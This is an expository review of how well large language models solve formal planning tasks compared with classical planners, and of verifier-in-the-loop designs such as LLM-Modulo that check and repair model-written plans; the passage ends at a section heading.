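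Using strong planners as baselines guards against mistaking easy tasks for hard ones. A model that solves 90% of the tasks isn't impressive if a planner solves all of them in a second. But the planner must be solving the same kind of problem as the model. An optimal planner spends most of its time proving that no better plan exists, so it is a poor baseline for a model that may return any valid plan. A report that names Fast Downward as the baseline should also give the configuration, because the system has different ones for different problems.

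Katz and colleagues want researchers to report all the time, memory, model calls, retries and tools a system uses. Otherwise, a system that succeeds once in 20 attempts can look as good as one that succeeds on the first attempt.

Another useful check is to run the same tasks with meaningless names, so that `tighten_nut` becomes something like `xq7`. A classical planner gets the same result either way, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about nuts and spanners. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect on small Blocksworld tasks. As they renamed more of the predicates (the words for facts, such as "on"), the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although the tasks and their shortest plans stayed the same. Katz and colleagues are wary of such tests because odd names may confuse a language model for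 reasons that have little to do with planning. It therefore makes sense to report results with both sets of names and treat the gap as a measure of how much the model relies on familiar words.

The other check is to include unsolvable tasks, which expose a system that always returns a plan. The tester needs proof that these tasks are unsolvable, from an exhaustive search or a certificate. The tester must also count how often the system wrongly calls a solvable task unsolvable, because a system that always answers "unsolvable" would get every unsolvable task right.

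### Early results

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models whose plans can be checked by a program. The same group reported that year that current models succeeded only about 3% of the time on average. Their plans often looked plausible but failed validation. Many researchers concluded from results like these that language models can't plan, and some papers still cite low figures. In October 2026, for example, Debnath and colleagues cited a report that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks, although the model in their own experiment solved 67.5% of the tasks with ordinary names.

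### 360 new tasks in eight domains

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a very different result on a much harder test. The test has 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, with the same range of sizes as in the competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions.

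Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, the usual baseline in studies of language models, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings and repeated the test. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain each of the main systems solved.

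| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
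| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

With the ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. DecStar, which won the competition's speed track, solved 227 of the 360 tasks. Progress had been fast, since GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and its lead depends on the mix of domains. Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201 without the Childsnack domain, and Gemini would lead 229 to 203 without Rovers. The totals support the claim that the best model was about as good as the best planners on these eight domains, but a user can't predict from them which would do better in a new domain.

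The differences within domains are much larger. In Spanner, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 15. LAMA's longest Spanner plan had 21 actions, although the tasks have up to 474 spanners. LAMA probably does poorly here because it estimates the distance to the goal partly by ignoring the facts that actions delete. If spanners never wore out, one would be enough for all the nuts, so the estimate gets no worse when bob walks past the others. A language model only has to find the strategy of picking up every spanner and repeat it accurately.

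In Rovers, by contrast, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16. The task is to coordinate up to 29 planetary rovers that take samples and pictures and send back data. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well when plans repeat the same pattern of actions. Plans in Rovers are less repetitive than plans in Spanner. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also did worse than the planners in Miconic, where an elevator takes passengers to their floors and delivering them one at a time always works. The planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks and Gemini solved only 36. The length of the plans may be part of the problem, since LAMA's longest plan in Miconic had 1,438 actions.

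Models can produce very long valid plans. Several had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 produced one in Miconic with 1,729. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a plan that long would be valid about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5's accuracy per action on this task must therefore have been far above 99%.

### Disguised domains

Random names hurt some models' performance much more than others'. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 tasks, down from 157, a drop of 41%. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. GPT-4.1 solved none.

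Gemini may still have relied partly on memory, because a model can recognise a familiar puzzle under strange names. Corrêa and colleagues checked its written reasoning for signs of recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't identify. The differences are small and come from single attempts (in Transport, it solved four more tasks with random names than with the real ones), but they give no sign that recognition mattered much.

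The strange names in the renamed tasks made Gemini 3.1 Pro write far more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### What the plans cost

The planners each ran on one CPU core and usually solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. According to Corrêa and colleagues, even a model that matches a planner's coverage uses orders of magnitude more energy and time. With the models' computing resources, the planners might well have solved more tasks. In the abstract of a later invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the field's main conference, Seipp wrote that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice".

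Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and its score doesn't distinguish invalid plans from refusals. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a model can tell that a task is unsolvable.

### Hidden rules, agents and unsolvable tasks

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) does test this, and its results look much worse. It uses 50 tasks written in PDDL but gives the models only English descriptions. Three of the five domains are standard, and the two new ones involve distributing traffic between servers and assigning hospital patients to beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones.

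The researchers tested four models in two settings. Offline, the model had to write a complete plan or answer that there was none, using one of six prompting strategies that ranged from a plain request to elaborate schemes with many model calls. Online, the model worked as an agent, a program that acts step by step through tools, and the researchers tried three agent designs. The agent could inspect the current state, take an action or end the episode, and a single inapplicable action ended the episode in failure. The researchers ran every combination once on every task, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

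| Model | Offline, plain request | Best offline | Best online | Unsolvable tasks recognised, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 |

The percentages cover the 40 solvable tasks. The last column counts episodes rather than tasks because each model was tested on the ten unsolvable tasks under nine different strategies and designs.

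The best offline result, 31 of 40 tasks, came from GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step before giving the plan. The 95% interval runs from 65% to 90%. The result is probably a little too high because it is the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt on the same few tasks.

Prompting made less difference than the choice of model. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found no strategy that beat a plain request by a statistically significant margin, although with 40 tasks, a gain of less than 25 points could not have reached significance. Tree of Thoughts has the model write several partial plans, score them and continue the best. It used the most tokens, about 22 times as many as a plain request, and did worse than the plain request for three of the four models. Whatever the prompt, most failures came from inapplicable actions, which appeared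 in 89% of the failed offline plans.

The drop from offline to online is odd, because an agent can always do at least as well as an offline planner. It can collect the whole task description with four calls, write a plan as if it were offline, and then carry the plan out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this, and every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted into the agents' budget of calls, so the drop must come from how the agents behaved. Their infrequent checks of the current state can't explain it, because offline planners don't check the state either. The agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, and more than half of those that acted never checked it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

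The unsolvable tasks were small changes to solvable ones. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing, and another required stacking blocks in a loop. The systems recognised that there was no plan in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Thirteen of those 32 came from a single task in which a robot has no usable gripper and so can never pick up a ball. The systems wrongly answered "unsolvable" in only one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. In this study, an answer of "unsolvable" was therefore right 32 times out of 33, but an offered plan was hardly any evidence that the task could be solved.

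### Why the two studies differ

GPT-4o is almost certainly not a better planner than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its headline figure is higher, at 77.5% against 68%, but the two models were tested on very different tasks. The tasks in the October study can be solved in between two and 63 actions, which makes them tiny compared with the largest tasks in the competition domains. Corrêa and colleagues gave those domains to GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o and also not a reasoning model, and it solved less than 6% of the tasks.

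Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without reasoning training because they wanted to test claims about prompting strategies and agent designs that researchers had proposed for such models. A reasoning model already does some of what these methods are supposed to add. The study also limited each offline answer to 4,096 tokens, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 16 times as many for its reasoning alone. Its models read English instead of PDDL, so they could misunderstand a rule as well as misapply it.

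The October study is therefore good evidence that clever prompts and agent loops don't turn a weak planner into a strong one. As the paper acknowledges, though, it is poor evidence about how well reasoning models plan, so the 8.9% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

### Results for other reasoning models

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans are also short. They built Blocksworld tasks in which the cost of the best plan follows from a formula. In most of them, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The best plan then removes everything on top of these blocks and stacks them in the right order, with two actions for each block it moves:

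optimal cost = 2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini still found some optimal plans with more than 100. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Over the whole series, which went up to 220 goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks but only 21% optimally. With two goal blocks in each tower, where the simple strategy is no longer the best, it solved as many tasks as before but only 10% optimally.

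Bohnet and colleagues credit the models in the earlier study by Corrêa and colleagues with solving Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks in as many as 1,194 steps. But in that study, 477 blocks is the size of the largest task in the set, and the 1,194-step plan came from the planner LAMA.

Newer models have been tested too, but on other kinds of tasks. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning in topological space, where how things connect matters but their exact shape doesn't. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. It reached 82% on the easy ones, compared with almost 100% for humans. Every model did worse at planning than at reasoning. These tasks aren't in PDDL, so the scores can't be compared directly with the coverage figures above.

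The evidence suggests that reasoning makes models much better at recognising unsolvable tasks, but they still miss some. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in 2024. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) includes a test on 28 mazes that have no route to the target. GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a route in 25 of them without reasoning and in six with a medium amount of reasoning. Some of these errors may have come from misreading the mazes, which were given as pictures.

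How well models handle a task with no valid plan also depends on why there is none. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models cope far better with an explicit contradiction in their instructions than with missing information, where they tend to invent what they need. GPT-5 was the most robust of the models tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a necessary tool was absent. The three-nut Spanner task is closer to the missing-tool case, because its description contains no contradiction.

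Some tests separately measure the skills that planning seems to require. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the models they tested scored below 65% on most of these skills, including the basic one of identifying which actions are possible in a given state. A model that does poorly on this can still write a long valid plan, because it needs to find only one suitable action at each step, not all the possible ones.

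### What a perfect score supports

GPT-5's 45 out of 45 in Spanner is as good as a test result can be. Suppose its true success rate on such tasks is p. If the tasks are independent, it solves all 45 with probability p⁴⁵. To get a lower bound with 95% confidence, find the p that would make a perfect score just 5% likely:

p⁴⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 0.936

The result therefore supports a success rate of at least 93.6%, which still allows a failure on about one task in 16. With a single failure, as in Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44 out of 45 on the renamed version, the bound is 89.9%. Higher rates take many more tasks to establish:

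| Success rate to establish | Tasks needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Even 93.6% is slightly too high if someone chose Spanner for its perfect score, because any of the eight domains could have had one by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by eight, which lowers the bound to 89.3%.

The bound also applies to the average success rate over tasks of all sizes. If 15 of the 45 tasks were large, for example, the bound for large tasks alone would be based on 15 successes out of 15 and would be 81.9%.

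Above all, the bound of 93.6% applies only to tasks drawn in the same way and presented to the same model in the same form. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in those 45 Spanner tasks with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 38 of them, or 84%. The bound was calculated correctly, but it didn't cover renamed tasks. Someone who wants plans for a particular warehouse should therefore draw the test tasks from that warehouse's records, word them as its staff would, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

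## Checking each plan with an external verifier and trying again

A success rate gives the share of plans that will fail, and a validator can identify which ones. When Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, it confirmed valid plans for 245 of the 360 tasks. The model and VAL together would have been a sound planner if they had returned only those plans and reported failure on the other 115 tasks. The obvious next step is to have the model try those 115 again.

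### The loop, step by step

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues named this design LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes plans, and programs called critics check them. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether a plan respects preconditions, deadlines and resource limits. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models. For a task in PDDL, VAL can serve as the hard critic.

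Take the Spanner task with two nuts, and suppose the model first proposes the six-action plan in which bob uses spanner2 twice. VAL simulates the plan and gets as far as the last action. For an invalid plan, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains, VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. A small controller program can turn this into a message:

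```
Action 6, (tighten_nut gate spanner2 bob nut2), is not applicable.
(useable spanner2) must be true, but it is false.
```

The controller then resends the original request to the model with the rejected plan and the message. If the model just puts spanner1 into action 6, VAL rejects the second plan too, because bob walked past spanner1 and isn't carrying it. The next message includes this error, and the third proposal may well add the missing pickup. If it does, VAL accepts the seven-action plan and the loop returns it.

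The loop stops when every hard critic accepts a plan or after a fixed number of rounds. A critic may report only that the plan is wrong, name one error, or list all the errors, and a critic built on a planner can also suggest part of a plan. If the proposals keep failing in the same way, the controller can change the prompt to get a different kind of plan.

People take part at only two points. An expert helps to build the task model once per domain, and the user clarifies the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because correcting plans round after round would take too much of a person's time, and the person could end up doing the planning by giving hints.

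Some critics need the plan in a different format, and a language model can convert it. The critic's verdict then applies to the converted plan, so the loop should return that version.

### What the loop guarantees

Soundness is easy to prove because the loop returns only plans that the verifier has accepted, and a sound verifier accepts only valid plans. This guarantee doesn't depend on where the plans came from, so unlike a measured success rate, it still holds when the foundation model or the prompt changes. However, it only covers validity in the verifier's model of the task.

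Completeness is at best probabilistic. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Retrying therefore helps a lot on tasks that the model sometimes solves, and very little on tasks that it almost never solves.

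On an unsolvable task, the verifier rejects every proposal, and nothing in the loop shows that it should stop. How strongly repeated failures suggest that no plan exists depends on how good the model is at such tasks. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of having a plan. If the model would solve a solvable task of this kind with probability 0.3 per try, ten failures lower that chance to about 3%. If the probability per try is 0.01, the chance is still 47%. A loop that runs out of rounds should therefore report only that it found no plan, because reporting that none exists would require an unsolvability certificate.

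### GPT-4 and o1, with and without a verifier

The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models far behind current ones, so their success rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they test the parts of the loop separately.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 tasks in each of four domains. Two were planning domains, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. The others were colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In one setup, GPT-4 checked its own answers. In the others, sound verifiers checked them, with VAL used for the planning tasks and short programs for the rest. The setups with feedback had up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage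 of tasks solved.

| Setup | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound verifier, reports only "wrong" | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Sound verifier, names first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| Sound verifier, lists all errors | 83 | 6 | 34 | – |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
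| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four domains, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then ran out of rounds on worse ones. In a separate test on Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones. By these counts, a third of the plans it accepted were invalid. (The paper puts GPT-4's overall accuracy on this test at 71.8%, although the same counts give 82.4%.)

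Stechly and colleagues conclude that having many guesses and a sound verifier matters, and that the content of the feedback makes little difference. This conclusion fits three of the domains, where repeating the original prompt did about as well as any feedback. Repeating the prompt also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failed attempt. The conclusion doesn't fit Blocksworld, where accuracy was 87% when the feedback named the first error and 60% when it said only "wrong". With 100 tasks, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

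The repeated prompts also show how much p varies between tasks. With a 40% chance per try on every Blocksworld task, GPT-4 would have solved all but about one in 2,000 within 15 tries. It solved only 68%, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with the reasoning model o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of PlanBench's standard Blocksworld tasks unaided, so they added harder ones with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions. They also used three scheduling problems and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be impossible to undo. The loop ran for up to ten rounds and ended earlier if progress levelled off.

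| Test set | Tasks | o1-preview alone | Cost | With verifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld | 110 | 23.6% | $52 | 98.2% | $139 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | $43 | 43.6% | $203 |
| Hard graph colouring | 50 | 64% | $27 | 94% | $56 |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | $68 | 65% | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities | 200 | 4% | $131 | 15.5% | $535 |

On hard Blocksworld, the feedback must have made later tries better than the first. Seven independent tries with a 23.6% chance each would solve about 85% of the tasks, and fewer if some tasks were harder than others, but the loop solved 98.2% in seven rounds. The verifier also lowered the cost per solved task from $2.00 to $1.29, but in Sokoban that cost rose from about $6 to $8.50.

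A cheap model in a loop with a verifier can outperform a more expensive model without one. On a calendar-scheduling test, the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, with a verifier and up to 50 rounds, solved 97% of the tasks for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. However, the classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard PlanBench tasks in an average of 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their LLM-Modulo loop on problems it can solve. The loop is mainly for problems that no planner accepts as input.

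The o1 study also shows that a plan verifier can't catch a false claim that a task is unsolvable. o1-preview failed to recognise 73 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, returning an empty plan for 19 and a full plan for 54. VAL would have rejected all 73 plans. But when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, o1-preview called 11.5% of the solvable tasks unsolvable. VAL can't check that answer because there is no plan to simulate, so a loop that stopped on it would have wrongly given up on those tasks.

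### A replication from 2026

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, ran a similar loop on PlanBench with at most five rounds. Besides VAL, they used a plan recogniser, a program that infers a plan's likely goal from its actions. If that goal differs from the task's, the model gets a message about the mismatch.

| Model | Blocksworld, alone | With feedback | Mystery, alone | With feedback |
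|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

As in 2024, feedback helps most when the model already solves a fair share of the tasks, and it does little when the model solves very few. But the effect on GPT-4o is smaller than the table suggests. In a separate breakdown, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given the task description in English, solved 55.0% of the Blocksworld tasks without feedback and 69.5% with it, a gain of 14.5 points rather than 34.

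DeepSeek-R1 had almost no room for improvement on ordinary Blocksworld. The verifier is still useful there, because a user with 100 plans, one of them invalid, may have no other way to find the invalid one.

### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Many systems use a fallible verifier, such as a language model. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. The probability that an accepted plan is valid then depends on what fraction of the proposed plans are valid.

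| Valid proposals | Valid plans accepted, per 1,000 proposals | Invalid plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 99 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The same judge is therefore fairly useful on easy tasks and close to useless on hard ones. Retrying can make things worse, because on an unsolvable task this judge wrongly accepts one proposal in ten, so a loop of ten rounds will return an invalid plan 65% of the time. With a sound verifier, extra rounds cost money but can't cause the loop to return an invalid plan.

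If the judge rejects a valid plan, the loop usually just needs another round, but if it accepts an invalid one, the user gets a bad plan. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore ask for the two error rates separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the judge accepts invalid plans, which is the more serious error.

The table assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, but they often aren't when the same model writes and checks the plan. If a model writes a plan without accounting for spanners wearing out, it may miss the same error when it checks the plan.

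### Language models as judges

The poor results for self-checking in 2024 depended a lot on the prompt. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told Gemini 1.5 Pro to copy out the preconditions of each action in its plan, check them and write down the resulting state, much as VAL does. The model had up to ten rounds to improve its plan. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when it judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. When VAL judged the plans instead, the rate was 91.5%.

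The researchers then simplified the checking prompt in stages, using 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of these at the first try. After ten rounds of checking and revising, it had solved 79.5% with the full instructions and the PDDL domain file. Removing the domain file lowered this to 74.4%, removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%, and also removing the instruction to verify each action lowered it to 57.5%. Careful simulation in writing thus added more than 20 points to the first-try score, while vague self-criticism added almost nothing.

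The loop with VAL reached 91.5%, only slightly above the 89.3% for self-checking, but VAL also identifies the 8.5% of tasks that failed. With self-checking, 10.7% of the final plans are invalid, and the model has approved many of them. Bohnet and colleagues found that wrongly accepted plans were the most common error and wrongly rejected ones were very rare. The gap was wider on harder tasks with up to seven blocks, where self-checking without voting reached 79.5% on the test tasks, compared with 92.7% with VAL.

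A newer model makes a much better judge. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench were valid, and it was right 99.59% of the time. Their figures imply that it accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans. At that rate, if only 10% of proposals were valid, about 4% of the plans it accepted would be invalid. This is far better than 49%, but PlanBench's plans are short, and we can't assume the same error rates on plans with hundreds of actions. Even in theory, transformers can't learn to verify plans of every length in every domain.

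Outside formal domains, people can disagree about whether a plan is correct. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for mistakes in household action sequences, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. People had recorded the sequences, and the aim was to clean them up for use as training data for robots. One model, the judge, flagged unnecessary or missing actions, and another revised the sequence. This repeated until the judge flagged nothing more, or for at most five rounds.

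The researchers compared the judges with human annotations. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of the actions it flagged were errors. DeepSeek-R1 flagged no correct actions but found only 68% of the errors. The best combination of judge and reviser found 90%. By the third round, 96.5% of the sequences had reached their final form. But a judge that misses one error in ten can stop flagging actions while the plan still contains a mistake. Some of the flagged actions were also correct, such as picking up a plate a second time while setting the table.

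### Learned graph verifiers

Another approach is to train a small network just to check plans. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans that chain software tools, where one tool's output becomes the next one's input. It turns each plan into a graph, with the tools as nodes and the order of use as edges. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, then scores the plan as a whole and estimates how likely each node and edge is to be wrong.

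Real data rarely show where a plan goes wrong, so Hao and colleagues created faulty plans from correct ones by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. They trained the network to find these errors. After training, if a plan scores below a threshold, a language model may replace or insert tools where the network flags a likely error. The system keeps the revised plan only if it scores higher than the original.

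With GPT-4o writing the plans in one go, this raised accuracy from 34.2% to 43.8% on tasks with machine-learning tools and from 72.8% to 78.8% on everyday services. When GPT-4o revised its plans without a verifier's help, accuracy on everyday services fell to 48.2%. Accuracy here means matching a reference plan exactly, so the test may count a valid alternative as wrong. The network still gives no guarantee, because it has learned what correct plans usually look like and can give a low score to an unusual plan or a high score to a familiar-looking mistake.

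### Formal models that a language model writes

Ramani and colleagues also tried to get a formal check without writing a formal model by hand. They had a language model translate the task and the plan into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that determines whether a formally described system has a given property.

In the translation, each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and the initial state sets the starting values. Each action becomes a rule that changes the variables if its preconditions hold, and a counter keeps the actions in order. The property to check is that the goal eventually becomes true. For bob's six-action plan, a correct translation would change `useable spanner2` to false at action 5, so the rule for action 6 would not apply. The second nut would stay loose and the check would fail.

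| Model and method | Correct, of the plans it decided | Undecided | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 80.4% | 0% | 8 |
| GPT-4o, with NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% | 16 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 99.6% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5, with NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% | 47 |

Both models did better when they answered the question directly. The undecided cases are those where NuSMV couldn't read the translation. If they count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV classified about 89% of all plans correctly.

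The model checker's reasoning is reliable, but it applies to whatever the language model wrote. If the translation leaves out that spanners wear out, NuSMV will correctly prove that the wrong system reaches its goal. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. A person can find such an omission by reading the translation, which isn't possible with a direct answer. Inspecting one task model that will check thousands of plans makes more sense than generating and inspecting a new translation for each plan.

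### Having a planner repair the plan

A program with access to the task model can often repair errors as well as report them. In *GAVEL* (2026), a validator simulates a robot's plan, and a repair procedure makes edits that follow directly from the action model. If the robot is too far away to grasp an object, the procedure inserts a step to go to it. If the object is in a closed container, it inserts steps to go to the container and open it. The language model gets the list of errors only when no such edit is available. This allows several repairs between calls to the language model, which saves time and money. The procedure also keeps a record of the plans it has already checked, which prevents its edits from repeatedly returning to an earlier plan.

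A full planner can repair any plan for a solvable task, but it may end up doing all the planning itself. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tested repairs on plans from a range of models, many of them small, for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a plan were executable, whereas the reference plans had 8.4 actions. Simple text edits, such as swapping the names of two blocks throughout or keeping only the part that matched a reference plan, raised the success rate from 21.9% to 27.5%. Fast Downward, a full planner, then took over from the last state that each plan shared with the reference plan, and solved all the remaining Blocksworld tasks.

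But in 52.3% of the Blocksworld cases, the planner's part was as long as the entire reference plan, so the model's actions saved no steps. The method also needs a reference plan from a planner before it can start. It would make little sense as a way of getting plans, and Armony and colleagues used it to measure how far off the models' plans were.

Repair is also risky in domains with dead ends. A repair program might keep the five executable actions of bob's invalid plan and call a planner to complete it. But those actions leave bob stuck at the gate with one spent spanner, and the planner correctly finds that no plan exists from there. To stay complete, the program must be able to discard more and more of the model's plan and eventually start again from the shed. With a sound and complete planner, repair is then sound and complete too, but so is the planner alone, so the model's plan can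 only save some time.

### Tasks without a formal verifier

Nobody has a PDDL file for planning a wedding, a holiday or most office work. Bohnet and colleagues study self-critique mainly because they consider it unrealistic to expect a perfect verifier for most planning tasks of interest. This objection to relying on external verifiers is fair, and the available answers to it are all partial.

One answer is to combine critics that each check part of the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of NASA mission planning, where people and programs each examine a plan from their own perspective and can at best report finding no problem. If every critic is sound for its own part, an accepted plan has all the properties they check, but no other properties are guaranteed. In Spanner, a critic for routes and a critic for what bob is carrying would both accept the plan that reuses spanner2,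 because neither tracks wear.

A simulator can also serve as a critic by running the plan and recording what happens. This removes the need to write down the preconditions separately, but someone still has to write the simulator, and its results are only as reliable as its match with the real world.

A third possibility is to have a language model draft the task model and an expert correct it. VAL can then check every plan in that domain against the corrected model, so the expert's work no longer grows with the number of plans.

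External critics can also improve plans for requests in ordinary language, such as travel planning. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a benchmark on which the best prompting methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 0.7% of the tasks. They turned the requirements into separate critics, such as one that checks the budget and one that checks for repeated attractions. A language model helped to list the critics needed and wrote working code for several of them. With ten rounds of feedback, the success rate rose about sixfold, and with o1-preview it later reached 65%. An itinerary that passes the budget critic is within budget, provided the code is correct and the listed prices are up to date. Assessing whether the travellers will enjoy it requires a soft critic or the travellers' own judgment.

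## Searching step by step with the model in the loop

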